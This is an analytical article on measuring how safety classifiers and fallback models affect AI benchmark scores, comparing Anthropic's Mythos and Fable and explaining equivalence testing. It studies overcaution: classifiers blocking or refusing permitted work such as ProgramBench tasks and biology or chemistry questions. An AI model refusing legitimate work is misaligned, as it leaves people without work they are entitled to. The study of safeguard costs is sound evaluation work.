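A comparison also needs to define "off", because readers can't tell from a model's name which checks were active. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 without safeguards in its capability tests, but in one audit of the model's behaviour it left on every classifier except those for cybersecurity. Anthropic's own descriptions of one result also seem to conflict. In June, it reported that Mythos 5 scored 79% on OfficeQA, a test that uses old US Treasury documents, with the safeguard classifiers on. In September, it repeated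 the score but said that Mythos 5 had run without the production safeguards.

With a good log, the tester can split the difference in score into two parts. Suppose the checker flags a share $f$ of attempts. If $\Delta_F$ is the loss on those attempts and $\Delta_U$ the loss on all the others, the total loss is

$$\Delta = f\,\Delta_F + (1-f)\,\Delta_U$$

The second part should be close to zero. If it isn't, chance, delay or mismatched settings have affected the scores, or the checker is doing something that the log doesn't record.

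Estimating $\Delta_F$ is harder for agents than for single questions. An agent takes different steps each time it attempts a task, so the checker may flag one attempt and not the next. A tester can address this by also running the checker in the "off" condition, logging its verdicts without acting on them. The tester can then use the log to find the attempts that the checker would have stopped and see how they turned out.

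Anthropic seems to have made a similar comparison with ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Mythos made exactly 410 runs (41 flaws, five attempts each, two settings), which suggests that Anthropic applied the safeguards to those runs. The safeguards are meant to reduce performance on this kind of task, but the same method would work on permitted tasks, where any loss would be unwanted.

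### The published pairs

The last column of this table gives the score of the weaker model on its own. In June, that was Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos (checks off) | Fable (checks on) | Loss in points | Weaker model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 0.5 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 0.3 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Toolathlon | 61.7 | 61.7 | 0 | 59.9 |
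| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 | 82.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5.1 of both) | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 | 52.3 (Opus 5) |

A loss of zero is weak evidence if the weaker model is nearly as good as the main one. On OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a desktop computer, Opus 4.8 alone scores only 1.6 points below Mythos 5, so the score would hardly have changed even if the classifiers had handed over every task at the first step. The same is true of Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks that require many different software tools.

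SWE-bench Pro is better evidence because it consists of difficult bugs that require changes to several files, and Opus 4.8 trails by 11.1 points. A loss of 0.3 points would be expected if about 3% of attempts had fallen back and these were otherwise typical. But Anthropic reports Fable's score as a whole number, so the true difference could be anywhere from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 0.8.

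Equal averages can also hide a difference in reliability. On Toolathlon, each configuration had three attempts per task. Mythos solved 63 tasks on all three attempts and 72 at least once, while Fable solved 60 on all three and 74 at least once. A checker that interrupts only some attempts at a task could make a system less consistent in this way, but differences of two or three tasks are too small to show that it did.

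The June result that deserves the most attention is Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 20.9% of Fable's trials a classifier flagged something, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. If those trials explain the whole gap, the loss in each of them averages

$$\frac{88.0 - 84.3}{0.209} \approx 18 \text{ points}$$

Mythos had 445 trials. If Fable also had 445, about 93 of them fell back, and the system solved 16 or 17 fewer tasks as a result. The other four-fifths of the trials were unaffected.

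Eighteen points is much more than the 5.3 points that separate Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 on the whole test. If the flagged trials had been typical, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it usually does, Fable would have lost only 1.1 points overall. There are at least three possible reasons why it lost more:

- The flagged tasks may be the ones where Mythos is furthest ahead. About 70% of its lead over Opus 4.8 would have to come from a fifth of the trials. This is plausible, because the classifiers look for cybersecurity work, and on ExploitBench Mythos scores nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8.
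- The handover itself may do damage. Opus 4.8 inherits a half-finished job and a plan that another model made.
- Part of the gap may be chance. If Fable happened to do one point worse on the unflagged trials, the loss per fallback trial would drop to about 14 points.

Breaking down both models' scores by flagged and unflagged tasks would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic reports only the totals, without confidence intervals.

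The September pair supports the same conclusion. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, with an emphasis on science and engineering, including computational biology. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. The summary table also appears to put Mythos 5 at 45% and Fable 5 at 42%. These scores come without the share of trials that fell back to another model. In that release, flagged cyber tasks generally went to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology tasks to the newer Opus 5, which alone scores 52.3%. If the flagged trials had been typical and had all gone to Opus 5, a gap of this size would have required nearly 60% of trials to fall back. More likely, a smaller share fell back and scores on those trials dropped a lot.

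Fallback affects a system's behaviour as well as its scores. When Anthropic repeated part of its behaviour audit with Fable 5.1's classifiers and fallbacks in place, it found small regressions on several measures, because the model that took over was less well aligned. Anthropic had tested the full system separately to catch such effects, which tests of the main model alone would have missed.

### Where there is no pair

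Most tests in the June results have a score for only one of the two configurations. Only Mythos has scores for web research, advanced mathematics, physics, health and biology. Only Fable has scores for several tests run by outside companies, such as tests of reading business documents and automating office work. On a benchmark of legal work, Mythos scored 16.9% and Fable 13.3%, but Mythos's score is from the public tasks and Fable's is from a private set, so the 3.6-point gap does not isolate the effect of the checks.

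The missing pairs of scores matter because many of them are in the subjects that the classifiers cover. On FigQA, which asks questions about figures in biology papers, Mythos 5 scored 88.9% without tools. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 did worse because the classifiers flagged biology images, but doesn't say how much worse. It also published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. It says the classifiers trigger so consistently on these tests that the results would be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

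ProgramBench was missing for a similar reason. In this benchmark, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic counts this among the tasks that the cyber classifiers block, so it reported scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos and none for Fable. Yet rebuilding a program from its behaviour is also ordinary engineering work, for example when a company has lost the source code of an old tool. Readers would have learned more about how the classifiers affect legitimate users if Anthropic had reported a score for Fable, even a poor one.

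These gaps weaken the general claim that Fable's scores match Mythos's except where the classifiers trigger. The claim is probably true, but it is nearly true by definition. Judging the safeguards requires knowing how often they trigger on permitted work and what happens when they do. Of the June pairs, only Terminal-Bench 2.1 has both a flag rate and a loss.

By September, Anthropic was publishing ProgramBench scores for Fable, with 87.6% for version 5.1. In a related experiment with teams of agents, Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs but less than 1% of all turns. Both figures describe the same interventions, but neither shows how much performance was lost, because a single turn by a weaker model might do no harm or might send the rest of a long job in the wrong direction. Anthropic advises readers to use the experiment's scores to compare team arrangements, not as absolute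 measures of performance.

### Three ways to score a flagged task

Anyone who tests a product like Fable has to decide whether to accept the weaker model's answers on flagged tasks, count those tasks as failures, or leave them out. Let $u$ be the main model's score on unflagged tasks and $q$ the weaker model's score on flagged ones, with $f$ as before. The last column applies these three rules to Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Vals AI is a company that tests models on professional and academic work.

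| Rule | Score | Whose experience it describes | Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the fallback's answer | $(1-f)u + fq$ | A user of Anthropic's apps | 93.18% |
| Count a failure | $(1-f)u$ | A developer who hasn't set up a fallback | 55.56% |
| Leave the task out | $u$ | Someone whose requests never set off the classifiers | Between 89% and 100% (calculated) |

The first two results come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*. The third follows from them if those two describe the same run. The two scores differ by 37.6 points, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. They can't have flagged more than 44.4%, because Fable answered 55.6% correctly by itself. Dividing 55.6% by the share of unflagged questions gives the range in the table.

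The first two rules both describe what real customers get, because the effect of a flag depends on how someone reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback is automatic. Anthropic explains that the programming interface instead blocks by default and gives a category for the refusal, so developers who want a fallback have to turn it on or write their own. With the same weights and the same classifiers, the model therefore scores 93% on these questions under the apps' default and 56% under the programming interface's default.

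The third rule accurately estimates what the main model can do without checks only if the model would do equally well on flagged and unflagged tasks. Leaving out the flagged tasks overstates the model's ability if they are harder than the rest, and understates it if they are the ones the model is best at. Running the model with the checker inactive removes the need for this assumption, but most outsiders had no access to Mythos.

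Two models' scores are hard to compare when flagged tasks are handled differently for each model. In its September results, Anthropic scored flagged tasks as zero for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 received zeros for flagged tasks, but Opus models finished the flagged tasks that Fable 5.1 could not. Fable 5 scored about 17% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Some of that improvement may come from the different rule, but the published figures don't show how much.

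Toolathlon Verified, a corrected version of the earlier benchmark, has the same kind of problem. Fable 5.1 ran with its checks on, while the models it was compared with ran with theirs off. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%. Of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, 11 fell back to Opus 4.8, and the classifiers ended another four, which count as failures. If all 15 failed but would have succeeded without checks, Fable 5.1 would have scored 82.4% without them and come first. If all 15 failed and would have failed without checks too, its score would still have been 77.8%, below both Opus models. The published scores therefore rank the products as tested, but they can't be used to rank the models themselves because the checks may have changed the order.

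### Small averages and large losses

Vals AI published results under the first two rules for its whole suite. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged tasks, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, the same change of rule lowered Fable's score by 37.6 points and moved it from second place to 94th. Vals AI also found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

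The index changed so little partly because of the tests in it, which probably don't include GPQA Diamond. If the index is a weighted average of tests, GPQA Diamond can carry at most 0.6% of the weight, since a larger share would have lowered the index further. Other averages hide a loss by diluting it. If a checker makes the model fail every task in one subject out of a hundred, the average falls by at most one point.

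A claim that users lose nothing on permitted tasks therefore needs results for each subject, including the share of tasks flagged in that subject. The overall average can accompany these results but can't replace them.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release and accepted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Fable ranked first on the company's index of ten tests, with a score of 64.9. The fallback handled about 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions. Anthropic had put the figure for ordinary use at fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures are consistent, because tests with many science questions set off a biology classifier more often than everyday use does.

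The same evaluation included Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Fable scored 53%, with fallback on 9% of the questions. If refusals had counted as failures, it would have scored between 44% and 53%.

This score and the 59.0% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 on the same exam without tools are not a reliable comparison of the model with its checks on and off. The two scores differ by six points, but Opus 4.8, which is the same model in both reports, scored 49.8% in Anthropic's test and less than 46% in the one by Artificial Analysis. At least 3.8 points of the gap could therefore come from differences in testing. Much of the rest could be due to chance or to the way the testers graded the answers.

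### Comparing flagged with unflagged tasks

An outsider who can't switch the checks off might compare the tasks the checker flagged with those it didn't. The evaluators of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks whose results a program can verify, published figures for both groups. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over.

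The difference of 5.2 points doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback, because the flagged tasks may be harder or easier than the rest for reasons unrelated to safeguards. A classifier selects tasks by subject, and the flagged tasks were mostly scientific. If they were harder, Fable would have done worse on them even without a checker, whereas if they were easier, the fallback lowered performance by more than 5.2 points.

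A third model can serve as a rough control. GPT-5.5, which doesn't go through Anthropic's classifiers, passed 23.8% of the unflagged tasks, which Fable completed alone, and 24.0% of all tasks. This implies a pass rate of about 24% to 25% on the flagged tasks, so they were no harder for GPT-5.5. Fable trailed GPT-5.5 by one point on the unflagged tasks and by about seven on the flagged ones, which suggests that the safeguards lowered Fable's pass rate on flagged tasks by roughly six points. This estimate assumes that Fable without safeguards would trail GPT-5.5 by the same margin in science as elsewhere, which may well be wrong. GPT-5.5 may also have safeguards of its own that affect its score.

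One figure in the account doesn't fit the others. Fable reportedly refused about 35% of the tasks, but its combined pass rate was 22.0%. With a share of 35%, the combined rate should be

$$0.65 \times 22.8 + 0.35 \times 17.6 \approx 21.0$$

A combined rate of 22.0% corresponds to a share of only about 15%. Perhaps the 35% includes tasks that the evaluators excluded from the scores, or is based on a different way of counting refusals. The evaluators' results for individual tasks would resolve the discrepancy. Without them, neither share is a safe basis for calculating how often the classifiers intervene.

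The evaluators also had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work, because Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Without that search, they would have published a mixture of two models' results under one name.

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed the private puzzles. Outside evidence on Fable 5 was therefore patchy, and the only published comparisons described here with the safeguards on and off come from the company that makes the safeguards.

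### A safeguard that altered the model as it ran

Fable 5 launched on June 9 with a safeguard meant to limit help with developing frontier language models, including help with designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic was concerned that its model might speed up other developers who had weaker safety measures. Unlike the company's other new safeguards, which stopped a request or passed it to another model, this one involved what Anthropic called "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

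Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and apparent signs of distress. Anthropic then monitored these signs and found no increase in the version it launched. By June 11 it had replaced that version with a classifier that passes the request to an Opus model.

With the first version of the safeguard in place, a checksum would still have shown that Mythos and Fable had the same weights. But while the safeguard was active, the model could do less than its weights allowed. In that way, the safeguard was more like steering than a separate checker.

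It would also have been very hard to measure from outside. Refusals and fallbacks can be logged, but when a safeguard weakens the model during a run, the answer still comes from that model and may show no sign of the change. None of the three scoring rules can handle this, because there is no refusal to count or leave out. A tester with access to both configurations might notice that Fable did worse, but the loss would appear among the apparently unflagged tasks, where $\Delta_U$ should be zero, and could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

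The replacement may lower performance on a flagged request just as much, or more. But the apps now tell users which model answered, and the programming interface returns a category for each refusal, so an outsider can at least count how often requests are flagged.

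## Showing that two scores are equal within a margin

The smaller the test, the larger the loss that can pass for chance. Suppose a checker lowers an agent's true success rate from 80% to 70%, so the agent loses one success in eight. A tester who runs 50 tasks with the checker off and another 50 with it on has about a 21% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The other 79% of the time, the tester could truthfully report "no significant difference" despite the serious loss.

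An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. Small tests rarely produce such strong evidence. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) considered misreading non-significant results a far greater problem than treating every significant result as important. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* includes a count by Greene and colleagues, who examined 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant test for a difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

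AI developers make the same mistake. People who compress a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it is cheaper to run, often say that the result is practically as good as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 such claims and found that none stated a margin in advance or came with the item-by-item results a reader would need to check it. Anthropic described the rise in refusals under its first chat classifiers as not statistically significant, and that description has the same weakness.

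### Which test fits which claim

Medicine has long had a method for showing that two treatments are equivalent, because makers of generic drugs have to show that their product works like the original. As *Through the looking glass* explains, showing exact equality would take an infinite sample, so investigators choose a margin and show that the difference lies inside it.

Let $L$ be the true loss, meaning the score with the checker off minus the score with it on, so that a gain is a negative loss. Let $\hat L$ be the measured loss, $\mathrm{SE}$ its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in $\hat L$) and $m$ the equivalence margin. An *equivalence test* consists of two one-sided tests:

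$$\frac{m-\hat L}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\hat L+m}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645$$

Passing the first test rules out a loss of $m$ or more, and passing the second rules out a gain of $m$ or more. A result passes both tests exactly when the 90% confidence interval, $\hat L \pm 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$, lies between $-m$ and $m$. The multiplier 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly passing either test to 5%. A small sample makes it harder to show that the scores are equal within the margin, because it can make the interval too wide to fit between $-m$ and $m$.

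A *non-inferiority test* uses only the first half. It suits a new treatment that is cheaper or simpler than the old one and only has to be not much worse. The claims about checkers match the tests as follows:

| Claim | Test | What the 90% interval for the loss must do |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | Non-inferiority | End below $m$ |
| No gain | The opposite one-sided test | Start above $-m$ |
| No loss and no gain | Equivalence | Both |

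A difference between two scores can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. With enough tasks, almost any difference becomes significant, including ones that no user would notice. *NOLLI* (2026) compared the scores of 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean. Four of the models did significantly better in one language, but by 4.8 points at most, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

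Researchers don't agree on how strict a non-inferiority test should be. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses the upper end of the 90% interval, as in the table, while *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the upper end of the 95% interval. This choice can change the result, so testers should make it beforehand too.

### Two published pairs

Anthropic's June scores for Mythos 5 (checks off) and Fable 5 (checks on) came without intervals, but a reader can estimate them. The simplest method treats every attempt as independent. With $p_0$ for the score with the checks off, $p_1$ for the score with them on and $n$ attempts in each condition,

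$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, $p_0=0.880$, $p_1=0.843$ and $n=445$, assuming that Fable had as many trials as Mythos. For SWE-bench Verified, $p_0=0.955$, $p_1=0.95$ and $n=500$, the number of tasks. All results are in percentage points.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Standard error | 2.3 | 1.3 |
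| 95% interval | −0.8 to 8.2 | −2.1 to 3.1 |
| 90% interval | −0.1 to 7.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Smallest margin that supports "no loss" | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Smallest margin that supports "no gain" | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The last two rows use an idea from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reports the tightest margin its data support instead of a pass or a fail. This is useful for scores that are already published, because it is too late to set a margin in advance.

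On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 95% interval includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes a loss of eight points, which is more than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.8. The scores therefore can't show that users lose nothing. They are better evidence against a gain, as long as the attempts were independent.

On SWE-bench Verified, the scores narrowly support a margin of three points, but not two or one. Under the stricter 95% convention, the upper end of the interval is 3.1 points, so the test fails even at the three-point margin. Anthropic also rounded Fable's score to a whole number. If the unrounded score were 94.5%, the upper end of the 90% interval would be about 3.3 points, which also exceeds three.

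### Why 445 trials are not 445 observations

The 445 trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were five attempts at each of 89 tasks. If the model always solves some of these tasks and never solves the others, repeat attempts add no information, so 445 trials give no more information than 89. The 95% interval for the loss would then run from about −6 to 14 points. If every task were equally hard, all 445 trials would count in full, and real benchmarks fall somewhere between these two cases.

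*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. *Prediction noise* arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and *data noise* arises because the benchmark contains these questions and not other, equally good ones. More attempts at each question reduce only prediction noise. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench's published intervals for including only prediction noise. Such intervals describe how the model would do if it took the same 89 tasks again, but a claim about command-line work in general has to allow for both kinds of noise.

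Related questions cause the same problem as repeated attempts. The mathematics test MGSM consists of 250 questions, each in ten languages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error of a model's score as if all 2,500 items were independent and got 0.86 points. Treating each question and its translations as one group gave 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

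*Stateful CARS* (2026) applied the correction to agents that must obey a policy, which is close to the situation of an agent with a checker. The researchers had 90 paired runs and a margin of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the runs covered only 15 tasks. Resampling whole tasks gave an interval for the difference of −0.089 to 0.100. Treating the runs as independent would have given −0.089 to 0.089, which fits inside the margin. The researchers concluded that they could not certify non-inferiority and would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks. Two runs of the same configuration had moved the score by 0.133 in opposite directions.

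### Pairing the results by task

The calculations so far also ignore that both conditions used the same tasks. A hard task lowers both scores and doesn't affect the difference between them, and the tester can use this by comparing results task by task. Anthropic has not published per-task results for its pairs, so the counts below are invented, with totals close to the real scores on SWE-bench Verified.

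| | Solved with checker on | Not solved with checker on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with checker off | 462 | 16 | 478 |
| Not solved with checker off | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 476 | 24 | 500 |

Only the 30 tasks with different outcomes say anything about the loss. Let $b$ be the number solved only with the checker off, here 16, and $c$ the number solved only with it on, here 14. The measured loss is $(b-c)/n$, or 0.4 points, and its standard error is

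$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a 90% interval from −1.4 to 2.2. Without pairing, the interval would be −1.8 to 2.6. Pairing narrows it only slightly because outcomes in this example change fairly often. If only ten tasks had changed, six one way and four the other, the paired interval would be −0.6 to 1.4.

Luck explains most of the 14 tasks that succeeded only with the checker on, since a checker that only blocks can't solve a task. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran a small Llama model with changes that in theory make no difference, such as other hardware, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of the outcomes flipped. They used a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Flips are more frequent at the settings people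 normally use. A tester who saw only the 16 failures could easily blame the checker for all of them.

When there are several attempts per task, Miller's formula combines pairing with the correction for repeats:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $K$ is the number of attempts at each, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the average variances between attempts at the same task with the checker off and on, respectively. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the true loss differs from task to task.

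For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the answer depends on the last term, $\omega^2$. Suppose half of the variance in single attempts comes from differences between tasks and half from luck. If the checks lower the chance of success by about the same amount on every task, $\omega^2$ is close to zero, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 7 points, and the loss is significant. If the whole loss comes from about three tasks that the model always solves without the checks and never with them, the interval runs from −1.4 to 8.8 points, which includes zero, so the loss is not significant. A classifier that flags certain subjects tends to produce this second pattern. The published averages are the same in both cases, so the per-task results are needed to tell whether the loss is significant.

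### How many tasks a one-point margin needs

If $d$ is the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two conditions, a paired test with one attempt per task needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+z)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

tasks. For an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test when the true loss is zero, $z$ is 0.842. With $d=0.06$ and a margin of one point ($m=0.01$), this comes to about 3,700 tasks.

Singh uses the same formula with the same $z$ for equivalence tests, where it gives too few tasks. An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests that must both pass, and with 3,700 tasks the chance that both do is only about 60%. Raising that chance to 80% takes $z=1.282$ and about 5,100 tasks.

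| Tasks that change outcome | No loss, margin 1 | No loss and no gain, margin 1 | No loss, margin 3 | No loss and no gain, margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,240 | 1,710 | 140 | 190 |
| 6% | 3,710 | 5,140 | 410 | 570 |
| 12% | 7,420 | 10,280 | 820 | 1,140 |

Singh found a median rate of 12% across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. An on/off comparison should give a lower rate because the weights are identical. The figures in the table all assume a true loss of zero. If a checker actually lowers the score by half a point, only half of a one-point margin remains, and the tester needs four times as many tasks, or nearly 15,000 in the 6% case.

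Few agent benchmarks have even 1,000 tasks, but one way around this is to make more attempts per task. When a checker changes little, almost all of the disagreement is due to chance, and five attempts in each condition cut the number of tasks needed from 3,710 to about 740. Wang's measurements suggest that this works well for similar models. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two training runs that started from the same model, data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise. The saving disappears if the checker consistently causes failures on a few tasks, because $\omega^2$ is then large and more attempts don't reduce it.

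The other way is to count interventions. If a checker only blocks, retries or falls back, it can't raise or lower the score by more than the share of tasks in which it intervenes. If it doesn't intervene in any of 300 randomly chosen permitted tasks, that share is below 1% with 95% confidence, which supports a one-point margin in both directions without comparing scores. If it intervenes once, the same bound requires about 470 tasks. This method takes far less testing than a full comparison, but it works only for checkers that rarely intervene, and it can't detect whether a check slows the agent down or changes the text it receives.

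### Testing the test

A comparison that finds no loss of capability should also include evidence that it would have detected a loss if there had been one. Medical researchers call this ability *assay sensitivity*. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* lists a lack of assay sensitivity, along with small samples, among the reasons why failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

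*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes such checks in a study of compression and other ways to make models cheaper to run. Kaplan ran the unmodified model twice on 220 prompts and had another model rate the answers on a seven-point scale. The true difference between the two runs had to be zero, and he measured −0.05 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.08). He also included a method that in theory leaves the output unchanged, and during development it exposed two defects in his software that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. The test also detected losses from two methods already known to reduce quality, although the losses were about twice what he had predicted.

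Kaplan says that most of this applies unchanged to safety filtering. The equivalents for a checker would be a second run with the checker off and a run with a deliberately overstrict checker that blocks, say, 5% of permitted tasks. If the overstrict checker also passes the equivalence test, the test is too weak to show that the real checker leaves capabilities unchanged.

### Choosing the margin

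A margin chosen after the results are known can always be made wide enough for the scores to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, used a margin of seven points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were in. All five comparisons passed, but the paper calls the analysis exploratory and says that nobody had independently established that a seven-point difference is negligible.

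Run-to-run noise is one guide to choosing the margin. The matching runs of GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differed by two points, so an outsider could not reproduce a claim of equality within half a point. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of three points on a 100-point scale partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. But noise determines only which differences a test can detect, and users may care about smaller ones. Basing the margin on noise also gives a less careful test a wider margin.

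The gap between model generations shows how much a one-point difference in score matters. Medical regulators use a similar comparison. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes a method from US Food and Drug Administration guidance. Researchers first estimate how much better the existing drug is than a placebo and take the lower end of the 95% interval as its proven benefit. The margin must then be small enough to preserve a meaningful part of that benefit, typically at least half.

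In a test of a checker, the older model can take the place of the placebo. Mythos 5 beats Opus 4.8 by 6.9 points on SWE-bench Verified. If the 500 tasks are again treated as independent, the lower end of the interval is 3.6 points, and half of that gives a margin of 1.8. The smallest margin the published scores support is 2.7 points, so they don't show equivalence within 1.8. A three-point margin looks even more generous beside the 1.6-point gain over Mythos Preview, Anthropic's previous top model, which scored 93.9% according to Anthropic. A checker could cancel that entire gain and still count as "equivalent". On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same method gives a margin of 0.3 points, which is too small for any test with 89 tasks to confirm.

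The most direct guide to choosing a margin is how much users lose when the agent fails. If a team gives an agent 2,000 tasks a month and each failure takes an engineer half an hour to handle, every percentage point drop in the success rate adds ten hours of work a month. The team can then decide how many hours the protection is worth. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of two points for accuracy but advises a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. By the same reasoning, a hospital should accept a smaller margin than a hobbyist. A developer who serves both could publish the interval and let each apply its own margin.

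### Several benchmarks at once

A developer who claims no loss of $m$ or more on any of ten benchmarks has to pass all ten tests. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the claim is false, at least one benchmark has a loss of $m$ or more, and the test on that benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing. But true claims often fail. If each test has an 80% chance of passing when the checker is harmless, and the benchmarks are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes more than twice as many tasks on each benchmark.

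A developer who instead claims no loss only on the benchmarks that passed does need a correction, because ten tests give ten chances of a lucky pass. *PRISM* used 98% intervals rather than 90% for its five comparisons. The correction can turn a pass into a failure. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* tested compressed models on 542 coding tasks with a margin of three points. For two of the model sizes, the corrected probability of error was 0.051, just over the usual limit of 0.05.

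Pooling all the tasks into one test gives the narrowest interval, but it can hide a loss in one subject. Kübler and colleagues compare pooling with a test that looks only at the benchmark with the most significant drop. Pooling was better at detecting losses spread over all benchmarks, and the single-benchmark test was better when only one score had dropped. The single-benchmark test is therefore more suitable for a classifier that flags by subject, although finding no significant drop does not show that the scores are equal.

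### Why a saturated benchmark is too easy to pass

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated and plans to stop reporting it. Mythos 5 gets 94.1% of the 198 questions right, so even a perfect reviewer could add at most about 12 correct answers, and fewer if some questions are faulty.

Losses from fallback are also hard to see on such a benchmark because the weaker model gets nearly every question right too, as Fable 5's 93% on GPQA Diamond showed. Outright blocks are still visible in the score, no matter how easy the questions are.

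High scores also make the evidence for equivalence look stronger than it is. On 500 tasks, without pairing, the 90% interval extends about five points on either side of the measured loss when both scores are near 50%, but only one point when both are near 99%. The second result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points, even though the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference in ability. Tasks that no model can solve have the same effect.

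Removing such tasks makes a test more efficient, but it is risky when testing a checker. Kübler and colleagues ran a small Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, and found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never changed outcome. They recommend dropping questions like these when looking for damage from compression, since they take compute to run but don't help detect damage. A tester who does this has to adjust the margin, because a one-point difference on the full test becomes nearly two points on the remaining questions. With a checker, a model may answer an easy biology question correctly ten times out of ten, and a classifier that blocks biology may still stop the answer. Dropping the questions whose outcomes never vary by chance would therefore remove some of the ones a checker is most likely to affect.

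## Counting the legitimate work that a check blocks

A narrow interval on a benchmark shows how a checker treats the questions in that benchmark. Users ask about other things and in other proportions, and both affect how often the checker blocks them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first generation of Anthropic's chat classifiers. They ran one version, built to stop help with chemical weapons, on four kinds of material:

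| Material | Extra share blocked | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat app | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions | 1.50% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations that people had with ChatGPT | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, at graduate level | 26.05% | 260,500 |

The highest rate is almost 70 times the lowest. A tester using only the MMLU questions would have predicted less than half the real rate for chemistry conversations, and one using only GPQA would have predicted nearly eight times the real rate. Neither could have predicted the 0.38% rate, which is low because most people in the app were not discussing chemistry.

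### Real traffic and harmless lookalikes

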